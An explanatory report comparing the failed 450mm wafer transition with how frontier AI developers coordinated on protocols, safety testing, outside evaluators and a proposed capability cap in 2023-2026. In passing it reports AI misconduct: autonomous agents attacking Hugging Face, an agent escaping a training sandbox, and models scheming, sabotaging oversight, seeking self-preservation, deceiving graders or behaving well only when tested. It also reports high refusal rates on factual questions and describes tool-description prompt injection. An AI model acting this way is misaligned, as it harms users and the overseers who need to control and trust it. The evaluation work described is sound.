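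A 43% chance is hard to reach when a fab needs 40 types of tool. If the other 39 types are independent of one another, each has to be about 98% likely to be ready. The term "prisoner's dilemma" therefore fits rivals that make the same machine and are already confident that the transition will happen. Across the whole industry, refusal could last because no firm gained by ending it alone, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each firm would.

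George still thought the change was in the equipment industry's interest. He ran six scenarios through a cost model he had built and concluded that 450mm would force weaker suppliers to merge or close, leaving fewer, healthier ones. Even if he was right, this argument was unlikely to persuade suppliers that might be among the weaker ones.

Chipmakers could reduce a supplier's risk by paying for development themselves. In the example, a supplier whose customers cover the $300 million loses nothing if the other tools never arrive, so even a small chance that they will is reason enough to start.

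### What chipmakers paid for

Lithography had held up the first 300mm tools, and chipmakers now put money into it directly. In July 2012 Intel agreed to give ASML €553 million over five years to speed up its 450mm tools, partly as prepayment for machines, and promised advance orders (Intel, 2012). Intel also committed €276 million to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, a way of printing smaller circuits. TSMC joined in August with €276 million for both technologies (TSMC, 2012), and Samsung's contribution brought the total to €1.38 billion (ASML, 2012).

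The three companies also bought shares in ASML, and Intel's stake was to be 15%. ASML's chief executive said that Intel's investment would benefit every chipmaker, which is the free-rider problem. The shares partly remedied this, since Intel would receive some of the profit when a rival bought the tools Intel had paid to develop.

The other tools came under the Global 450 Consortium, or G450C, which five chipmakers and New York State announced in September 2011. IBM and GlobalFoundries joined the three companies from the 2008 agreement, and the work took place at a state college in Albany. The partners announced an investment of $4.4 billion over five years, though Electronics Weekly's *450mm Focus Goes West* later gave the figure as $4.8 billion. Most of the money was for new generations of chips rather than larger wafers. ElectroIQ's *The first 450mm clubhouse* (2011) pointed out that it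 covered two projects, and domain-b's *Firms line up $4.4 billion investment in New York* (2011) reported that IBM had committed $3.6 billion to the chip project.

That leaves about $800 million, close to the $825 million budget for 450mm reported in Fudzilla's *ASML pulls plug on new generation of computer chips*. Suppliers provided slightly more than half of it, and the state pledged another $200 million, so each of the five chipmakers would have contributed at most about $16 million a year. That is about nine times the average cost of belonging to I300I, but tiny compared with even Hutcheson's estimate of the total.

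### Thirty tools in Albany

G450C set targets and ran demonstrations much as I300I had, and it supplied test wafers. By May 2013 it had more than 60 staff, working alongside over 60 engineers from suppliers (Borst, 2013). According to the presentation *CMP2016* (Borst, Franca and Wang, 2016), the main requirements were that a 450mm tool process wafers at least as well as the equivalent 300mm tool and, by the time of volume production, handle at least as many per hour.

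In September 2013 G450C (2013) reported 30 tools in its two clean rooms. Only ten processed wafers, ten were measuring instruments, and the rest stored, sorted or otherwise supported the work. In 2010 a typical wafer had more than 3,000 defects of 90 nanometres or larger. By the third quarter of 2013 it had about 30, counted with an instrument that could detect defects of 35 nanometres.

The consortium also used the new size to change the wafer's design. It reduced the unusable band at the edge from 2mm to 1.5mm, which added about 700 square millimetres of usable silicon to each wafer. It also wanted to replace the notch in the rim with small laser marks on the back. All five chipmakers and at least a dozen suppliers worked on the marks. They planned to finish the SEMI ballot by about March 2014, but the specification was still a draft in February 2015.

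Lithography was again the largest gap. Without a 450mm scanner, G450C printed patterns by other methods and arranged to use equipment at a Nikon site. Nikon later delivered to Albany the first 450mm immersion scanner, which prints through a film of water. Paul Farrar, the consortium's general manager, said the main aim was to make 10-nanometre circuits on the new wafers in 2015 or 2016, according to Semiconductor Digest. *The State of 450mm Wafers. And Intel Gossip* (McLellan, 2014) reports that in January 2014 Farrar expected volume production in 2018 or 2019. By that January, the consortium counted 41 tools, including those at suppliers' and members' sites.

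### Chiang's account of TSMC's withdrawal

TSMC, one of the three main buyers, had already changed its mind, if Chiang's recollection is accurate. In his account, Intel pushed hard for 450mm, Samsung did not commit either way, and interest surged when TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, presented a 450mm timetable to investors. Around March 2013, Chiang went to Chang's office and advised him to stop promoting the larger wafer.

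Chiang regarded larger wafers as "a game for the big guy to take advantage on the small guy". Once a new size arrives, suppliers put their best technology into tools for that size. A smaller chipmaker that cannot fill a larger fab then cannot buy the newest equipment. TSMC had gained from this at 300mm, when its competitors were smaller companies such as UMC. By 2013 its main competitors were Intel and Samsung, both larger than TSMC.

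He made the point with rough numbers. TSMC had 6,000 research engineers, and he guessed that Intel had 8,000. If each company needed 3,000 of them for the new wafer, TSMC would have 3,000 left to develop smaller circuits and Intel would have 5,000. TSMC's available research staff would fall from 75% of Intel's to 60%. The argument depends on the change taking about as many people at each company, which is plausible for developing a process but less so for equipping many fabs.

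Chang then asked suppliers for their views. The chief executive of Applied Materials, who was visiting that day, spoke against 450mm. Chiang later visited Applied, KLA-Tencor and Lam Research, and all three were opposed. Tokyo Electron refused to see him. After at least ten internal meetings, Chang decided to withdraw TSMC's support. To avoid seeming short-sighted, the company would say its priority was advanced technology.

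Chiang says he delivered this message at a private meeting that ASML arranged during SEMICON West in July 2013. Bill Holt, who ran manufacturing and process development at Intel, urged everyone to share the cost. Samsung's two representatives said nothing. When Chiang explained TSMC's position, Holt was upset and walked away. Chiang says Intel announced the next day that advanced technology was its priority too, which he describes as the end of the 450mm wafer.

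This is one participant's recollection, recorded almost nine years later, and he had a leading part in the story. He got some details wrong. He thought IBM had led the change to 150mm and Intel the change to 200mm, when Intel had led the first and IBM the second, though he warned that he didn't remember it well. He also said nobody talked about 450mm after the meeting, but G450C was still installing tools that autumn and testing them in July 2016. His account of the reasoning inside TSMC is more credible than his date for the end of the project. Charlie Demerjian of the website SemiAccurate heard similar doubts at the same trade show. In *ASML stops 450mm dead*, Demerjian (2013) reports that everyone the site spoke to there thought 450mm would miss the 10-nanometre generation and have to wait until 2018.

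### Intel's empty fab and the end of the consortium

The first public sign of trouble came in December 2013, when a Dutch site reported that ASML had stopped work on 450mm. In Silicon Semiconductor's *WWK*, an ASML spokesperson called it a pause until customers made clear whether and when they wanted the tools. Much of the engineering would also be useful for 300mm scanners. According to Fudzilla, ASML told shareholders it might spend Intel's 450mm contribution on other projects.

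Intel pulled back from 450mm in 2014, reportedly because its existing fabs were underused and a new one, Fab 42, was an empty shell, according to SemiWiki. With idle 300mm capacity, Intel had little need for larger wafers. That November, Alain Kaloyeros, who ran the Albany institute, predicted that production would begin between 2020 and 2023, three to five years later than first expected. Times Union's *Albany benefits from longer 450mm timetable* (2014) attributes the delay to Intel's change of plans and presents it as good news for the region, which could expect more years of investment.

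The extra investment did not come. Overclock3D's *450mm silicon wafers see uncertain future as G450C consortium collapses* relayed a report that two founding members had stopped their 450mm work, and SemiWiki dates the end of TSMC's participation to 2016. The consortium closed at the end of that year. *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* (McGrath, 2017) reports that its members had the option of a second phase but decided that the timing was wrong. DV Hardware (2017) reported that they still called the programme a success, which is defensible for the engineering, since the wafers, carriers and transport system worked. Hutcheson told McGrath that 450mm was "probably dead for another five to ten years".

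### Why 300mm survived its slump

The 300mm transition had also lost members, missed its target date and left suppliers with tools they could not sell, but it recovered within about three years.

| | 300mm | 450mm |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers involved | 23 founding members of I300I and Selete | Five members of G450C |
| Suppliers | Agreed to pay for development | Largely opposed, though many built test tools |
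| Chipmakers' money | Dues and testing | Nearly half of G450C's budget, and research money for ASML |
| Demand | Slump in 1998, boom in 2000 | Intel had spare capacity, and TSMC put smaller circuits first |
| Standards | Mostly published before volume production | Wafer, carrier and load port published by 2015 |

The 450mm standards were arguably in better shape than the 300mm ones had been, because the industry could adapt the earlier standards and had no dispute over open cassettes. Standards therefore can't explain why the 300mm move succeeded and the 450mm move failed. A refusal by chipmakers to pay can't explain it either, since they gave suppliers more direct help than they had in the 1990s. That help was still far from enough to cover a full set of tools, and suppliers other than ASML had little protection if their customers changed their minds.

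The suppliers' opposition mattered more. In the mid-1990s they expected to earn back their investment in a fast-growing market, and by 2008 they knew how long that could take. But their resistance might have weakened if several large customers had placed firm orders, as George's fear of secret development suggests. Hutcheson also said suppliers would have little choice if chipmakers really spent the money.

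Too few customers were left to do this. An Applied Materials vice president quoted by Silicon Semiconductor expected only five or six companies to use 450mm wafers. When Samsung and LG left I300I in 1997, the remaining members and Selete's ten companies still made up most of the market. At 450mm, when one company withdrew from the group of three, suppliers lost a large share of expected orders and their investments became riskier.

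The small number of buyers also changed what each stood to gain. Cheaper chips were worth less to TSMC if the move to 450mm also lowered costs for Intel and Samsung and left TSMC behind in making smaller circuits. None of the three needed 450mm to keep lowering its costs, because each could do so on its own by shrinking its circuits. The slump had delayed the move to 300mm, but most large chipmakers still wanted it. In 2013, if Chiang is right, one of the three buyers that 450mm depended on no longer wanted the move, and his argument about engineers would still have applied if demand had recovered.

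## What rival AI developers have agreed on so far, 2023 to 2026

The move to 450mm wafers depended on three large buyers. There are almost as few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The leading ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and several companies in China. Since 2023, many of them have adopted a common way to connect models to other software, and most have made similar promises to governments about severe risks. They have agreed on much less about how to test models for those risks or report the results.

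### Connecting models to other software

A language model relies on other programs to look up an order or change a file. Until late 2024, each AI application generally needed its own connector for each outside service, so five applications and 100 services could require 500 connectors. If each application and service implements the same protocol once, only 105 implementations are needed. Makers of 200mm tools had faced the same multiplication with carriers and loading heights.

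Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as open-source software. An application that uses MCP connects to a small program called a server, which gives it access to a database, a calendar or some other service. The application and server first exchange the protocol versions they support and the functions they offer. The application then requests a list of available actions, and the server returns each action's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. When the model selects an action, the application sends the request to the server in a fixed format and passes the result back to the model. Like the load port standard, MCP covers only the connection, so a company can adopt it without revealing how it trains its models.

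OpenAI launched its own connector format, ChatGPT plugins, in 2023 and closed it the following year. In March 2025 it adopted MCP, which its rival Anthropic had released four months earlier. Google announced support in April, and Microsoft built the protocol into its products. Owning the standard brought little extra profit (D in Farrell and Simcoe's model) because Anthropic charged no licence fee and any company's model could use the connectors that others wrote.

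Anthropic still controlled the MCP specification, which might have worried competitors. In December 2025 it gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after widely used open-source software. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the new body, with support from Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Its board decides on budgets and new projects, while MCP's maintainers make the technical decisions. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 public MCP servers at the time of the transfer.

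Adopting MCP takes some engineering, though free software kits can do much of it. A company that doesn't adopt it faces no penalty, but its customers lose access to thousands of existing connectors unless somebody rewrites them, which is a stronger incentive than most standards bodies can offer.

The protocol does much less for safety. Its specification states that applications must get a user's consent before they act, but also that the protocol can't enforce this. An application can therefore be fully compatible and still be unsafe. For example, a malicious server can hide instructions in the description of an action, and a model may follow them.

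### Tests that cover more than one company

MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, published a safety benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024. It tests how a chatbot responds to about 12,000 prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, hate, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. A group of AI models checks whether each answer breaks the rules for its category. MLCommons keeps the prompts secret because a developer could otherwise train a model to answer only those prompts safely. It published a second set of about the same size for practice.

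A chatbot is graded "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its answers are unsafe. The other grades compare it with a reference system made up of smaller, openly available models. A chatbot gets "Very Good" if it gives less than half as many unsafe answers as the reference, "Good" for between half and one and a half times as many, "Fair" for up to three times as many and "Poor" for more than that. If the reference gave unsafe answers to 2% of prompts, a chatbot at 0.8% would be "Very Good" and one at 4% would be "Fair".

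No model earned "Excellent" in the first round of MLCommons' testing. Anthropic's Claude models and smaller models from Google and Microsoft got "Very Good", while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model got "Good". These results are comparable because every model was given the same test. But the prompts were single messages, so the test could not show how a model behaves over a long conversation or when it acts on its own for hours. It also could not show whether a model behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested. All three are now among the main concerns about frontier models.

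MLCommons tested models that were already public, so the testing required little from their developers. A developer that disliked its grade could ignore it, because customers and regulators generally did not require one.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more demanding exercise in the summer of 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), conflicting instructions, invented facts and scheming. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for flattery, cooperation with misuse, self-preservation and attempts to undermine oversight. Both companies relaxed some of their models' usual safeguards for the tests.

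OpenAI and Anthropic each found strengths in the other's models. According to VentureBeat, models trained to reason at length generally resisted jailbreaks well, and OpenAI's o3 tested as better aligned than Claude Opus 4. Anthropic was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. In OpenAI's tests of factual questions, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Which behavior is safer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

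The exercise produced a separate set of results for each company's tests. Each set compares both companies' models on the same questions, which makes the exercise one of the few direct comparisons between them. The comparison was uneven because each company had developed its tests mainly on its own models and knew much better how to run those models. Anthropic said that designing such scenarios involves so many choices that "no single research team can explore the full space". That is a good argument for sharing tests, but the two companies did not agree on a common set.

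The exercise also depended on each company's permission, and no rule required a developer to keep cooperating. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its models that same summer, accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test their models internally and externally before release. Sixteen companies accepted the more specific Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The original 16 included the four American developers named above and China's Zhipu AI.

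Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to name the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable without further safeguards. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies chose their own thresholds and ways of measuring them.

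Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a policy by December 2025, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, updated its survey of the policies' common elements. The 12 included all the leading American developers, though xAI brought only a draft to the Paris summit and then missed its own deadline for the final version. In 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise of transparency by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a first safety document on it. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The commitments set no deadline for such a document and provided no body to settle the dispute.

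The companies' safety frameworks use different scales, so a model may cross one company's threshold but not another's. OpenAI classifies dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical", Google DeepMind defines "Critical Capability Levels", and Anthropic built its framework around "AI Safety Levels". OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Part of its commitment therefore depends on what its rivals do, much as each chipmaker's investment in 300mm wafers depended on what other chipmakers did.

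The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, signatories must write a risk framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model and, with some exceptions, have outsiders evaluate it. Signatories must also report serious incidents by a deadline that depends on the harm, from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious injury to someone's health.

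OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the law. Meta still has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. The act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and enforcement of these duties is due to begin in August 2026. This is the only agreement described here that is backed by a clear financial penalty.

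Outsiders can't easily check how well signatories follow the code, because companies send their full model reports to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only when the risk warrants it. Signatories also commit to state-of-the-art evaluations, but the code doesn't prescribe a particular test, so two companies can comply with results that nobody could compare.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, was weaker, with no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", so a signatory could arguably refuse testing it considered inappropriate without breaking its promise. Less than a month after the signing, there was little compliance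 to check.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers had let outsiders test their models for years, but on restrictive terms. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from OpenAI's contracts with testers. Testers had to submit their work for written approval before publication, and anything they found by using an unreleased model was confidential. OpenAI offered to pay them regardless of the result, and some declined payment.

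Pressure for better terms grew after autonomous OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Companies also promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

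Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access. It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. A month later, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

The table compares three of these arrangements. It draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms Mowshowitz quotes.

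| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, pledged as ongoing | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts |
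| Company's control over reports | No veto, but can require redactions in set categories | Can request redactions of confidential information | Can request redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
| Right to disclose the effect of redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's terms improve on its earlier contracts because the assessors no longer need OpenAI's approval for their conclusions. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can also take disputes to that committee. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

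But Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish what it learns about that model. The public has no other way to study it. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined.

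METR has a narrower task at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work.

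Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask for more people, that no standards exist for this kind of evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. These are pilots, and Transluce already expects a broader assessment in early 2027, but Altman had promised more than the pilots provide.

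*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, had recommended in September that assessments be continuous and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A six-week visit cannot meet that standard, because evaluators can find faults in the tests OpenAI ran before December but not in those it runs in March.

### What METR could publish

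METR published its first results from the Anthropic arrangement on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

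Chipmakers kept their recipes out of SEMATECH for the same reason, but I300I could test an etcher without knowing those recipes. Nobody can judge how much AI is speeding up a company's research, however, without seeing how that research works.

The redactions matter because small differences in wording can carry a lot of information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate but did not reveal how close that estimate was to two.

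In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but disagreed with the company about its early-warning threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly crossed. METR had earlier reviewed Anthropic's February report (2026) and expected the company to revise the public version, which suggests that outside reviewers can affect what a developer publishes.

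The assessors have no power to make a company do anything more. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. He also points out that METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some of its people have close social ties to them. He wrote in September, before METR published its disagreement. That publication is some evidence of independence, but it doesn't answer his point about authority. If either company ended its programme, it would face criticism and perhaps a charge of breaking the White House accord, but the assessors could not force it to let them back in. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and access.

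### Can anyone compare the results?

As of December 2026, no two frontier developers appear to report their safety evaluations using a common method that would let readers compare the results. In September, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims about risk, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A good score on a published test may only show that a company trained its model to do well on that test.

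AI companies use some of the same tests. OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-5 included METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete and a virology test from SecureBio, and both organisations also work with Anthropic. But these tests mostly measure what a model can do, which is only part of what makes it safe. Scores on the same test can also reflect the software around a model as much as the model itself. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that a weaker model with better surrounding software could outperform a stronger one.

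Rival AI developers came closest to a common method in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR assess the risk from AI agents working inside their companies, and METR followed one process for all four within the same month. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Rival developers can evidently accept the same assessment when an outsider runs it, although this was a pilot and each company still publishes safety evaluations in its own way.

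The autumn's assessments are less comparable. METR studied the pace of research at Anthropic, but at OpenAI it is to study one training run and the systems that monitor models. METR also worked under different terms for different reviews of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers another part of the August report. METR began that review before the October announcement, so Anthropic could still veto its publication, though Anthropic made no redactions. Apollo's July assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, compared the model with other OpenAI models and with earlier versions of itself, so it could show whether OpenAI was improving but not how OpenAI compared with Anthropic.

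Evaluators have made more progress on the conditions for their work. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* cites AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. AEF-1 requires evaluators, among other things, to have a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce will use the standard to document its working conditions at OpenAI, which should help readers judge how free it was to investigate. AEF-1 does not make two assessors' measurements comparable, just as a rule on clean room access would not have settled how I300I should count a breakdown.

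Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes closer to a common method. It proposes that assessors test specific safety claims by a developer and try to prove them wrong, and it invites other developers and evaluators to adopt the same design. At OpenAI, Apollo will test four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert attempts to work against its developer:

- training did not encourage it
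- strong tests do not bring it out
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

Anthropic or Google could ask an assessor to test the same four claims. The companies would still have to agree on what counts as an attempt and how thoroughly the assessor must search for one, because a short search with weak tests is more likely to find nothing.

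## What a shared safety standard for AI would require

Even if every frontier developer tested its models against the same four claims, each could still train models as powerful as it liked. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman asked rival developers to agree on a standard that would limit how far AI may exceed human ability.

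The proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI can get would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To exceed a limit, a developer would have to show adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not suggest a level for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty. They argued that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it.

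Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had outlined how such a limit might work. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Developers would commit not to exceed a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

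### How perplexity works

A language model works through a text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To score a model, its developer gives it a text it has not seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually followed. The loss L and the perplexity are

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^L

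where N is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_N are the recorded probabilities. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The logarithms add up to −4.61, so the loss is 1.15 and the perplexity is 3.16. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among about three equally likely tokens. A perfect prediction would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

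OpenAI has tracked this score privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has used some of its own code as the test text and kept it out of training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives several of the results. The last two columns of the table below convert them, assuming natural logarithms.

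| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A later model that solved open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.70–0.68 | 2.01–1.97 | 50–51% |

Pachocki wrote that he did not know what the new capabilities would be. Past scores offer little guidance because nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score, as the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when OpenAI published the scores.

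Perplexity is attractive mainly because it keeps falling as models improve. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that it has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But a lower score doesn't always mean a more accurate model, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves. On a series of questions with two possible answers each, a model that always gives the right answer a 60% probability will pick it every time, and its loss is 0.51. A second model gives the right answer a 90% probability on nine questions out of ten and 10% on the other. It is wrong a tenth of the time, yet its loss is only 0.33 because it is usually more confident.

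### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, answered OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists them: loss misses improvements from reinforcement learning, developers can change the number by changing how they train the model or format the test, and a cap might push developers towards riskier methods.

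Loss depends only on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, and the figures Kaplan published for OpenAI's models show how much it can add.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index is Anthropic's version of one from the research group Epoch AI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it combines many benchmarks by jointly estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability, so it can compare models that took different tests. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Mowshowitz makes the similar point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little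 in loss, though they came out almost three years apart.

The third drawback Kaplan identifies follows from the first. If developers cannot improve pretraining under the limit, they will spend more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. A model that learns from rewards can learn to deceive the grader if deception earns a higher score. Developers could also use the wait to find better training methods, as Lorica notes, and then advance quickly once the limit rose.

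In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, the capability index still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. A cap would therefore slow progress by about half, with an uncertainty range of a quarter to two-thirds. Ivanov calls this the most a cap could achieve and says the result may not apply to the leading private models. If companies couldn't use pretraining, they would probably put even more effort into the other methods.

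### One score for every company

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so readers can compare the slopes of their curves but not the levels. They also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models each assign a passage a total log probability of −90. If one model divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 120, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. Dividing by the number of characters instead would give both the same score, and several OpenAI staff replied that this would not be hard.

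Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. Hypothetically, a developer could train its base model to put 6% of its probability on a meaningless token that never occurs in real text. Every correct token would then get only 94% of its original probability. This would add −ln 0.94, or about 0.06, to the loss, so a model at 0.70 would score 0.76. The developer could later block the token and restore the model's original performance.

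An outsider with access to the models could fix the part of the problem that doesn't come from dishonesty. Ivanov measured all his models on the same texts, chose material written after their training data ended, and adjusted for differences in tokens. His main result was much the same for code and for ordinary web pages. Frontier developers keep their base models private, so they would have to give an evaluator access. Kaplan's post mentions embedded evaluators as one check, while neither of OpenAI's two posts names an outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief.

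Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Together these cover more of the risk than loss does, but developers would have to agree on more definitions and would have more to argue about when a model neared a limit.

### How long the companies have to agree

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR study, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss across 13 published models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, a company with a model at 0.76 would need more than two and a half years to reach 0.70. At the later rate, it would need less than five months. By comparison, I300I and J300 published their joint guidance, on matters such as slot spacing, 20 months after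 I300I was founded.

The faster rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. That would produce a sharp drop without lasting acceleration. The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes partly from how OpenAI measured it.

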